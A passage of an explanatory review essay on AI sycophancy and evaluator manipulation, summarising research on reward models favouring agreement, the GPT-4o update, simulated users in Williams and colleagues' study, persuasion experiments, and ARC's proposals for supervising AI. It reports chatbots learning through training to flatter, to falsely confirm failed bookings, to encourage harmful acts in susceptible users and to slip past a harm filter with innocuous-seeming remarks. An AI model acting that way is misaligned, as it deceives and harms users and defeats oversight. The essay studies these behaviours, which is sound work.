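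Shapira and colleagues then trace the rewards back to raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreement gets a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are above zero. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons and still give correction the higher average reward. Suppose they compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine cases, and prefer the tenth correction by 99 to 1. The average log-odds are (9 × ln 1.5 − ln 99) / 10, or about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward.

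### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions, a minority but large enough to matter.

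The researchers next applied a simple form of optimisation called best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before it. The sign of the reward difference therefore predicted the direction of change, consistent with the theory. The test covers factual questions with planted mistakes, and provides weaker evidence about people's accounts of their own lives, where a correction is harder to write and to recognise.

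Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would stop sycophancy from rising. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers whenever the user's belief is false. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 30 percent. Other researchers have shown that such penalties can work. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false, and needs a detector that recognises agreement even when a model conveys it through tone or omission. A policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

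### The GPT-4o update

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on prompt writers' verdicts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' verdicts.

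A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is a verdict of this kind. OpenAI used such clicks to help train the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it launched because early users liked it, despite the doubts of some expert testers. After withdrawing the update, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term user feedback, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

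The clicks and the early users' approval both came from people judging replies to their own messages, and neither measured how those people fared afterwards. Collecting more verdicts of this kind would only have strengthened the case for launching. The testers' impression was weaker statistical evidence, but it was the only one of the three signals that did not depend on whether users enjoyed the replies.

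The Decoder also reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claimed developers deliberately used RLHF to make a model more flattering after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. If he is right, some sycophancy was a product decision rather than a side effect of training.

### How often people prefer the agreeable answer

The GPT-4o case can't show how common the preference is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, looked for it in three public collections of human verdicts. HH-RLHF contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues' workers made for Anthropic. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people who entered their own prompts on an open website. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses at a time. The researchers scored how agreeable each response was and compared the preferred response with the alternative:

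| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

These gaps are modest, partly because so many pairs are tied. When one response was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment.

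Much of the preference was also justified. The gap depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally like it. The first row supports them, since raters should prefer a response that accepts a true statement. The last row still fits the simple explanation, because Chatbot Arena users who made an invalid moral claim preferred the more agreeable response far more often than the less agreeable one. In the same dataset, the overall gap grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in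 HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Who votes and what instructions they receive therefore seem to matter as much as any general taste for agreement.

The small gaps are only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, training can magnify a modest preference. If agreement by itself earned the 59-to-41 advantage seen in HH-RLHF, then by the calculation above, training at a pressure of 2 would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30 to 47 percent. Second, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons but still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded. Those labels fit both "agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user", and only cases where the user is wrong can distinguish the two.

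The study did not train any models on these datasets, so it can't show which lesson a model would learn. It also compared agreeableness without holding other qualities fixed. In Chatbot Arena the two responses usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may have won for its clarity or detail. Sharma and colleagues did adjust for such qualities, which is one reason the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

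### Agreement without human raters

An AI judge has the same problem as human raters if its instructions reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

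The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a judge whose rubric emphasised the value, and another copy with a judge whose rubric emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test prompts and the second on 36.9 percent. A model trained with a neutral judge did so on 37.9 percent. The difference between the groups was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended. By then, the copy trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite for all 20 values.

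This is good evidence that a kindly worded rubric can teach a model, at least a small one, to agree too much. The researchers had searched for values with this effect, so the result can't be used to estimate how often developers' rubrics have it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Most of the inappropriate agreement also appeared under the neutral judge, so these rubrics added only a little.

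A larger effect appeared after training, when models received information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 prompts that invited inappropriate agreement, and varied what came before each prompt:

| Placed before the prompt | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
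| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| Long conversations with users, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation, but no profile | −1.5 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of some other person made little difference. Because the users were synthetic and the prompts were written to provoke agreement, the figures measure how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often the problem occurs in real use.

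The result complicates the earlier remedy of giving chatbots more information about their users. Kempermann and colleagues found that a judge who knew about a vulnerable user rated the same advice as less safe, which suggests that such information would help. But it can also make a chatbot agree with users when it should correct them. A profile that says someone has epilepsy helps the chatbot decide what to warn them about, while one that says they value independence and distrust doctors may push it toward reply A.

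Users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement also got more inappropriate agreement. Without any profile, the average rate was 34 percent for them and 14 percent for users who seemed open to disagreement. So the people who most needed correction were the least likely to get it, even without counting systems that learn to target susceptible users.

### How much more often models endorse what users did

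Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open models, on three sets of messages. The first contained general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the community had decided that the poster had. The third contained statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one sent some documents.

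The headline result of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The underlying figures are differences in percentage points, not relative increases. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of cases, which a relative increase of 49 percent would raise to about 58 percent. The models' rates, given in a 2025 preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ranged from 77 to 94 percent and averaged 87, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The models endorsed the user in 51 percent of the Reddit posts and 47 percent of the harmful statements. The article doesn't explain how it arrived at 49, but the average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7.

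The method makes the contrast look sharper than it is because the rates leave out every reply that took no explicit position. This removed between 57 and 86 percent of the models' replies to requests for advice and 68 percent of the human ones. Across all the replies in the preprint's table, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25 percent of the time and humans about 12 percent. The models still did so twice as often, but the difference is 13 points instead of 48.

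The Reddit posts have a different problem, which is that the researchers included only those where the community had blamed the poster, so the human endorsement rate had to be zero. Any independent judge who sometimes disagreed with that community would score above zero. Still, a rate of 51 percent is hard to explain as ordinary disagreement, and the researchers found similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline.

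### What validation does to people in a conflict

The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of a Reddit post that the community had condemned, and read a reply that either defended or criticised the author's actions. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both had to be polite and empathic.

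The table shows how participants who received the sycophantic replies differed from those who received the critical ones:

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

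When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read validation. Neither the reply's tone, warm or neutral, nor telling participants that it came from an AI significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. One likely reason for the effect is that the sycophantic replies seldom mentioned how the other person might see things.

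The last row of the table matters most for training. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. A reward model fitted to their ratings would favour the replies that made them less willing to apologise. Participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation. Unlike the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study, they never saw a result that might have made them regret their ratings.

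It is less certain that the validation harmed anyone. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether validation made people more stubborn or criticism made them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval, but a group that received no reply could have provided a baseline. The experiments also deliberately used real conflicts that were ambiguous, such as leaving someone off a guest list. Some of those participants were probably in the right, and a chatbot told to condemn them may have given them worse advice than the validating one. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because a community had judged them, though that is another human verdict. The experiments measured only intentions, and nobody asked the other people in these conflicts whether things had improved.

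### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They had 1,510 people in the United States each make ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included how to invest money, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much tax an imaginary person owes, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the sycophantic one differed only in having an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

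The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. For the other chatbot the figure was 77 percent. The researchers measured how far apart the final choices were between people who had leaned in opposite directions:

| Condition | Distance between the two groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.03 |
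| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

With the ordinary chatbot, the distance between the groups shrank by about a fifth. It would have grown if chatbots simply reinforced what people already thought. It shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, and only one decision, about the price of coffee, showed a marginally significant change the other way. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart.

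The likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot flattered people and informed them at the same time. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the participant's leaning, and the participant had probably overlooked those. On questions with a correct answer, the conversations reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra time to think does not explain the effect, which depended on what the chatbot said and was no larger for decisions that people thought about for longer.

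Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they are in the opposite direction from the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected.

The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less than the ordinary one did, although the difference was not always significant. It still made participants more certain that they had chosen well, so a developer who compared the two by asking people how confident they were in their decision would have picked the worse adviser.

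### How far the two studies conflict

The results look contradictory mainly because the studies compare different things. Cheng and colleagues compared validation with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, and then with a more sycophantic one. Where the comparisons overlap, both studies found that more sycophancy left people closer to where they had started. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe sycophancy as having a real effect, which useful information outweighed in their tasks.

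Cheng and colleagues argue that people's preference for sycophantic models gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann see no demand that would push developers to increase it. Both can be right if people much prefer a chatbot that is somewhat on their side to one that condemns them, but gain nothing from still more support. The market would then keep sycophancy near its present level, which fits another of Conlon and Schwardmann's results. All 54 other models they tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

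The same pattern would explain the small gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in preference data. When two responses are about equally supportive, raters choose on other grounds. Their preference for agreement affects their choice when one response supports the user and the other says the user is wrong, and those comparisons teach a model whether to correct people.

The studies also cover different parts of life. Few people have much pride invested in a tax estimate, and most would be glad to learn that they had it wrong. They have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where people's identity or self-regard is involved. The decision to stop taking epilepsy tablets depends on a medical fact that a chatbot can supply, but it may also matter to the person's sense of being well again.

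Nobody has tested whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people in a personal conflict worse off than no chatbot. An experiment could randomly assign people with a current quarrel to discuss it with an ordinary chatbot, write about it alone, or do neither, and then ask both people in each quarrel a month later whether it had improved or worsened. The other person's answer would be especially useful, since that person never received the chatbot's validation.

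## Evaluators whose own standards are changed

Suppose the person with epilepsy talks to a chatbot every day for a year. The chatbot never misstates the risk of seizures, and it doesn't simply agree with them. But it often suggests that a life run by tablets isn't fully one's own, and they gradually come to believe this. They stop the tablets and have a seizure in the bath. They know exactly what happened and why, and they still say that they would make the same choice again and that the chatbot did them good.

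A deceived rater would change their verdict on learning the facts. This person already has the facts, and what has changed is how they weigh them. With the invented figures used earlier as the starting point, the user's values might change like this over the year of conversations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping, with no seizure | 1 | 4 |
| Stopping, with a seizure | −10 | −1 |
| Average at a 30 percent risk | −2.3 | 2.5 |

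The risk is the same in both columns. Asking for a verdict after the outcome, as Liang and colleagues propose, stops a policy from gaining by making people misjudge that risk. But a policy can still gain by changing the values in the first two rows, because people will base the later verdict on the new values.

It is harder to say whether this person is worse off than it would be if they had merely had the facts wrong. If a seizure is bad for anyone who has one, the chatbot harmed them whatever they now think. If living well means getting what one wants, the answer depends on whether their old wants or their new ones count. Parfit imagined someone who makes another person addicted to a drug and then supplies it free for life. The drug gives no pleasure, but the addict wakes each morning with a strong desire that a dose satisfies at once. If one adds up satisfied desires, the addict's life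 has improved, yet hardly anyone would want to be addicted in this way.

### The advertisement for paperclips

Christiano and colleagues face this problem because their plan for supervising a powerful AI leaves the harder judgements to people's future selves. People today don't have to know what a good world in fifty years looks like, as long as they can trust each day that they will judge at least as well the next.

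The chain breaks if something changes what people value along the way. In ARC's example, a person sees an advertisement and comes to love paperclips. They then welcome a world full of paperclips and endorse what has happened to them. Even a direct translator would give reassuring answers to all plain questions about the person's safety, because those answers are true. The person is alive, fed and unhurt, and nobody has tampered with a camera.

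One of ARC's two proposals is to let people whom the AI has not influenced judge the world. They would see the paperclips and the people who adore them, and could object on those people's behalf. But if the AI informs these judges, it can influence them too, through what it chooses to tell them. If they learn very little, they keep the mistakes of the time when their isolation began. A judge cut off from all news since 1975 would still tell parents to put babies to sleep on their front, and might think today's parents had fallen for propaganda. Uninfluenced judges may also become hard to find, since even people who avoid AI live among people who use it.

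ARC's other proposal is to compare the versions of a person that might have existed. A person's next year could go in many ways, depending on whom they meet and what they read. Suppose they come to love paperclips in only 3 of 1,000 possible years, and the AI's plan leads to one of those 3. That is reason to suspect that the plan was selected because of its effect on them, and to give more weight to what the other 997 versions would say.

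An unusual opinion can still be correct. In 1970 very few possible versions of a paediatrician would have combined the studies of babies' sleeping position, and those few would have been right. The result also depends on which versions one includes. If the AI shows the advertisement in nearly every possible year, most versions will love paperclips. Excluding those years means deciding how much influence is normal, just as the formal definitions of harm need someone to choose a default. Nobody can interview the people they might have been, so someone, or more likely an AI, would have to predict those versions' opinions.

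### Telling manipulation from learning

Both proposals need a way to distinguish changes of mind that discredit a later verdict from those that improve it. People who learn to read, move abroad or have children often change what they value, and it would be odd to overrule their later judgements in favour of their earlier ones.

One approach is to look at how the change came about. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. The distinction is useful, but an advertisement could avoid the process without a single false statement. For instance, it could make someone love paperclips by showing paperclips beside happy families thousands of times, which gives the person no reason to inspect. The year of conversations about tablets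 is less clear. The person could have examined and rejected the idea that a life run by tablets isn't one's own, but may never have noticed how often the chatbot brought it up.

Philosophers call a related problem "adaptive preferences". Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference changed because its options were limited, not because it learned anything about grapes, and it neither chose nor noticed the process. Elster proposed that someone with autonomous preferences who prefers x to y with one set of options should not prefer y to x with another, though they may become indifferent. He also thought that reversibility helps to distinguish adaptation from learning. What people learn tends to stay with them when their options change back, whereas the fox would want the grapes again if someone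 lowered the branch.

Someone who loses their driving licence after a seizure may decide that they never liked driving. If they happily drive again once they get the licence back, their earlier preference was probably sour grapes. The same test could apply to someone who says they prefer a chatbot's company to that of friends, if they got the chance to make friends. But the lover of paperclips would pass the test, because they would choose paperclips whatever else was available. Elster's condition can detect resignation, but it is much less useful for detecting an implanted preference, which may last as long as one that comes from experience.

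Martha Nussbaum used the idea to criticise measures of welfare that rely on what people say they want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme raised the subject. Afterwards they were much less content and petitioned the local authorities for water and electricity. Surveys of their satisfaction before and after the programme might have made it look harmful.

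Nussbaum instead proposes a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and the ability to form relationships, that everyone should have regardless of what they have come to expect. A capability is a real opportunity that people can decline to use. Someone who chooses to fast has the opportunity to eat, which a starving person lacks. Leaving people this choice reduces the risk of paternalism but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

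Developers could measure similar opportunities among their users, such as whether they still see a doctor, have friends they could call, or can go a week without the chatbot. A change in a user's tastes would not by itself alter the answers. Developers could also ask users in advance what would count as a good result, then compare this with their verdict a year later. The person with epilepsy would probably have said at the start that a seizure in the bath would be a disaster. If the two verdicts conflict, someone should find out how the change happened, because the conflict alone doesn't show which verdict is right.

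### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Training a chatbot on real people's approval to see whether it learns to manipulate them would be expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from language models that played the users. There were four settings:

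| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to give in to something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking help | A booking fails, which the user can't see | Claim that it succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Action advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is likelier to do it |
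| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model had gone through safety training and rarely misbehaved, except in some action-advice cases. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training and became more extreme as it continued.

At first, every simulated user approved of the wrong things. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users reward good advice, until only 2 percent still rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those 2 percent and treat the rest properly. It could tell them apart by background information, for example that a user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also occurred without such explicit clues.

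Training on user approval can favour harmful replies even when only 2 percent of users are susceptible to them. Suppose that encouragement gains 1 point of approval from a susceptible user and loses 1 point from anyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. Once a model can recognise the susceptible users, it can give harmful replies only to them, and the other 98 percent have no chance to mark those replies down. Tests of average behaviour may not reveal the problem. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

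Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false success and learned to put users off the trip instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter was less likely to catch these remarks, which could pass for friendly concern. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, but it improved the models' scores on the public tests.

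These results are mostly about finding susceptible evaluators, not changing them. The false booking confirmations deceive users, and the users in therapy talk wanted encouragement from the start. Action advice comes closest to changing the evaluator, because the chatbot persuades an undecided user to act and the user gives a verdict afterwards. But the researchers had arranged for those users to enjoy the harmful action, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

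Every user in the study was a language model with instructions about what to reward, so the 2 percent figure was the researchers' choice, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The study shows that a model can learn through training to single out susceptible users if they exist and differ recognisably from the others. Paid raters are harder to single out because a model usually has no information about them, except when they hold the conversations themselves, as Bai and colleagues' workers did.

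### Why the setting matters

A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the same kind of training can have opposite effects in similar settings. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in all the settings except booking help. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, and checked whether this gap grew with model size. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model always had a larger gap, and −1 that it always had a smaller one.

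| Setting | Correlation between size and gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were less likely to exploit susceptible users in therapy talk but more likely to do so in action advice, although both settings involve a user who is considering something harmful. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the action-advice setting more like therapy talk in three steps. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. Describing the user's vulnerability outright added only a slight, unreliable effect. The results came close to those in therapy talk only after they also removed differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and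 exploiting a tone that asks for approval.

Safety training explains much of the protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited susceptible users in therapy conversations about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues generated five replies to each prompt and reinforced the better ones, so a model that hardly ever writes a harmful reply has little chance of learning to write more. Williams and colleagues had trained on the ten best-rated of every 160 conversations, and a rare harmful conversation could more easily turn up among that many.

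Good behaviour before training was not a reliable sign of safety. Three models from one family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no gap in therapy talk at the start. The 4-billion-parameter model still had no gap halfway through training, but then developed a larger one than two even smaller models. All these models are small by current standards, and their users were again simulated, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models or for real people.

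### What users of Claude rated highly

Evidence from real users is less alarming but harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models classified the conversations. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. As an example of an inauthentic value judgement, they describe someone who knows that a forest is ecologically important but, after talking to an AI, adopts the view that economic needs should come first, without noticing any pressure.

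A transcript rarely shows someone's authentic values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as users handing moral judgements over to Claude. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000. When the researchers included moderate cases, about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. In a typical pattern, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them, Claude gave a confident verdict, and the users accepted it.

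The researchers also looked for signs that the influence had affected people. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent, including messages written by Claude that people sent and immediately regretted, but no distorted value judgements. They acknowledge that this isn't evidence that there were none, because their method relied on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose standards have changed sees nothing to complain about, so the method would find no cases whether such changes never happened or happened unnoticed.

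In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average where users had clearly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where their value judgements or actions had become distorted. The researchers often recognised these distortions by the user's regret, so the low ratings may come mostly from people who had already rejected the influence.

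These comparisons don't show that users liked the influence itself. People rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated one where Claude had helped them reach their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from Claude to each prompt. This barely changed how often the replies were disempowering. The reward model apparently didn't reproduce the users' preference, but it wouldn't have corrected the behaviour either.

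### Users who lose insight

Delusions affect how people judge evidence as well as what they believe. Psychiatrists define them as fixed beliefs that don't change when evidence conflicts with them, so showing someone the facts may not help as it would with a deceived rater. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who considered their experience with a chatbot psychologically harmful, or whose families did. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

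Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. They also sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's belief. Dismissing such evidence may harm the user's later verdicts more than praise does, because it gives the user a way to explain away the next piece of evidence too.

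The study can't show that chatbots caused these delusions, or how common such cases are. The researchers found many of the participants through a support group and excluded conversations that showed no signs of delusion. Relying on volunteers also leaves out users who still believe that a chatbot has revealed their cosmic mission, since they would not come forward to report harm.

Friends and relatives might notice what such a user can't. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts collected by the same support group, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user. Raters with clinical experience found a loss of insight, meaning the user did not recognise that something was wrong, in about 22 percent of the users' accounts and 60 percent of the others. The difference may arise because people who lack insight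 are less able to report it, or because relatives mostly write about the most severe cases. Nobody verified the accounts, so they are more useful as a warning than as a measure of how often users lose insight.

Relatives are also the closest practical equivalent to ARC's uninfluenced judges. They know what the person used to care about, and they haven't spent months talking to the chatbot. But they can be wrong. For example, a family may call it a delusion when someone merely leaves its religion.

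### Covert and open persuasion

Persuasion experiments give a better idea of how far conversation can change ordinary people's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, AI systems and humans argued for positions on British policy. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

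The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length in a later experiment, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying more information. If the information is accurate, that fits Simon's description of persuasion better than his description of manipulation. The effects also went beyond opinions, with AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

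Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slow, hidden influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

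| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

This is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot can transform people's political views through remarks they don't notice. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of searching transcripts for regret. It compared randomly assigned groups, so it could detect changes that people hadn't noticed in themselves.

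One likely reason for the small effect is that a chatbot arguing covertly has to wait for the topic to come up. Someone who seldom mentions economic policy will hear few arguments about it, and if persuasion depends on the amount of information, a few asides won't achieve much. A chatbot that kept raising the subject would make more arguments but would also be easier to notice. Users can leave a conversation when a chatbot tries to persuade them, which is why Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared outside them.

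In another experiment, reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI talked with participants and tried either to strengthen or to weaken their political views. The conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots readily turn opinions into fixed beliefs, at least for most people and for politics. But the users in the delusion studies may be unusually vulnerable, and they spent far longer with their chatbots.

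A slow influence could still matter. One percent of 100 million users is a million people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so the shifts would partly cancel out across a population. They would not cancel out if a system pushed everyone the same way. The researchers also told their chatbot what to do, whereas training on users' approval could select whichever tactics worked best, as it did with the simulated users. And views on economic policy may be a poor guide to how people judge their own health or marriage.

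In the conversations where users seemed most affected, the influence was usually open and accepted. Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all the users who handed moral judgements over to Claude had asked for its verdict, often dozens of times. The invented year of conversations about tablets is therefore more plausible if the person comes back every evening to ask whether they are right to want a life without tablets than if the chatbot only drops an occasional hint.

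## Tasks beyond the evaluator's expertise

A rater may be unable to tell whether an output is harmful even if they can see all of it, want what the developer wants and are free of the system's influence. For example, someone without medical training can read the dose of an epilepsy drug that an output recommends, but doesn't know what a safe dose is.

How hard this is to fix depends on who could do better:

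| The task is beyond | Who could judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This rater | An expert reading the same text | A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer |
| Any expert in the time allowed | Experts with weeks instead of minutes, or several working together | A security flaw somewhere in 100,000 lines of new code |
| Present human knowledge | Nobody yet | Whether CFCs would damage the ozone layer, asked in 1973 |

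A developer can catch the wrong dose by paying a doctor to check it. Checking the code properly might cost more than writing it. In 1973, getting a reliable verdict on CFCs would have meant paying for new research. In 1975, an expert could have found the danger of babies sleeping on their fronts in the published studies, but not in a few minutes, so that case belongs in the second row.

### Lay readers and medical answers

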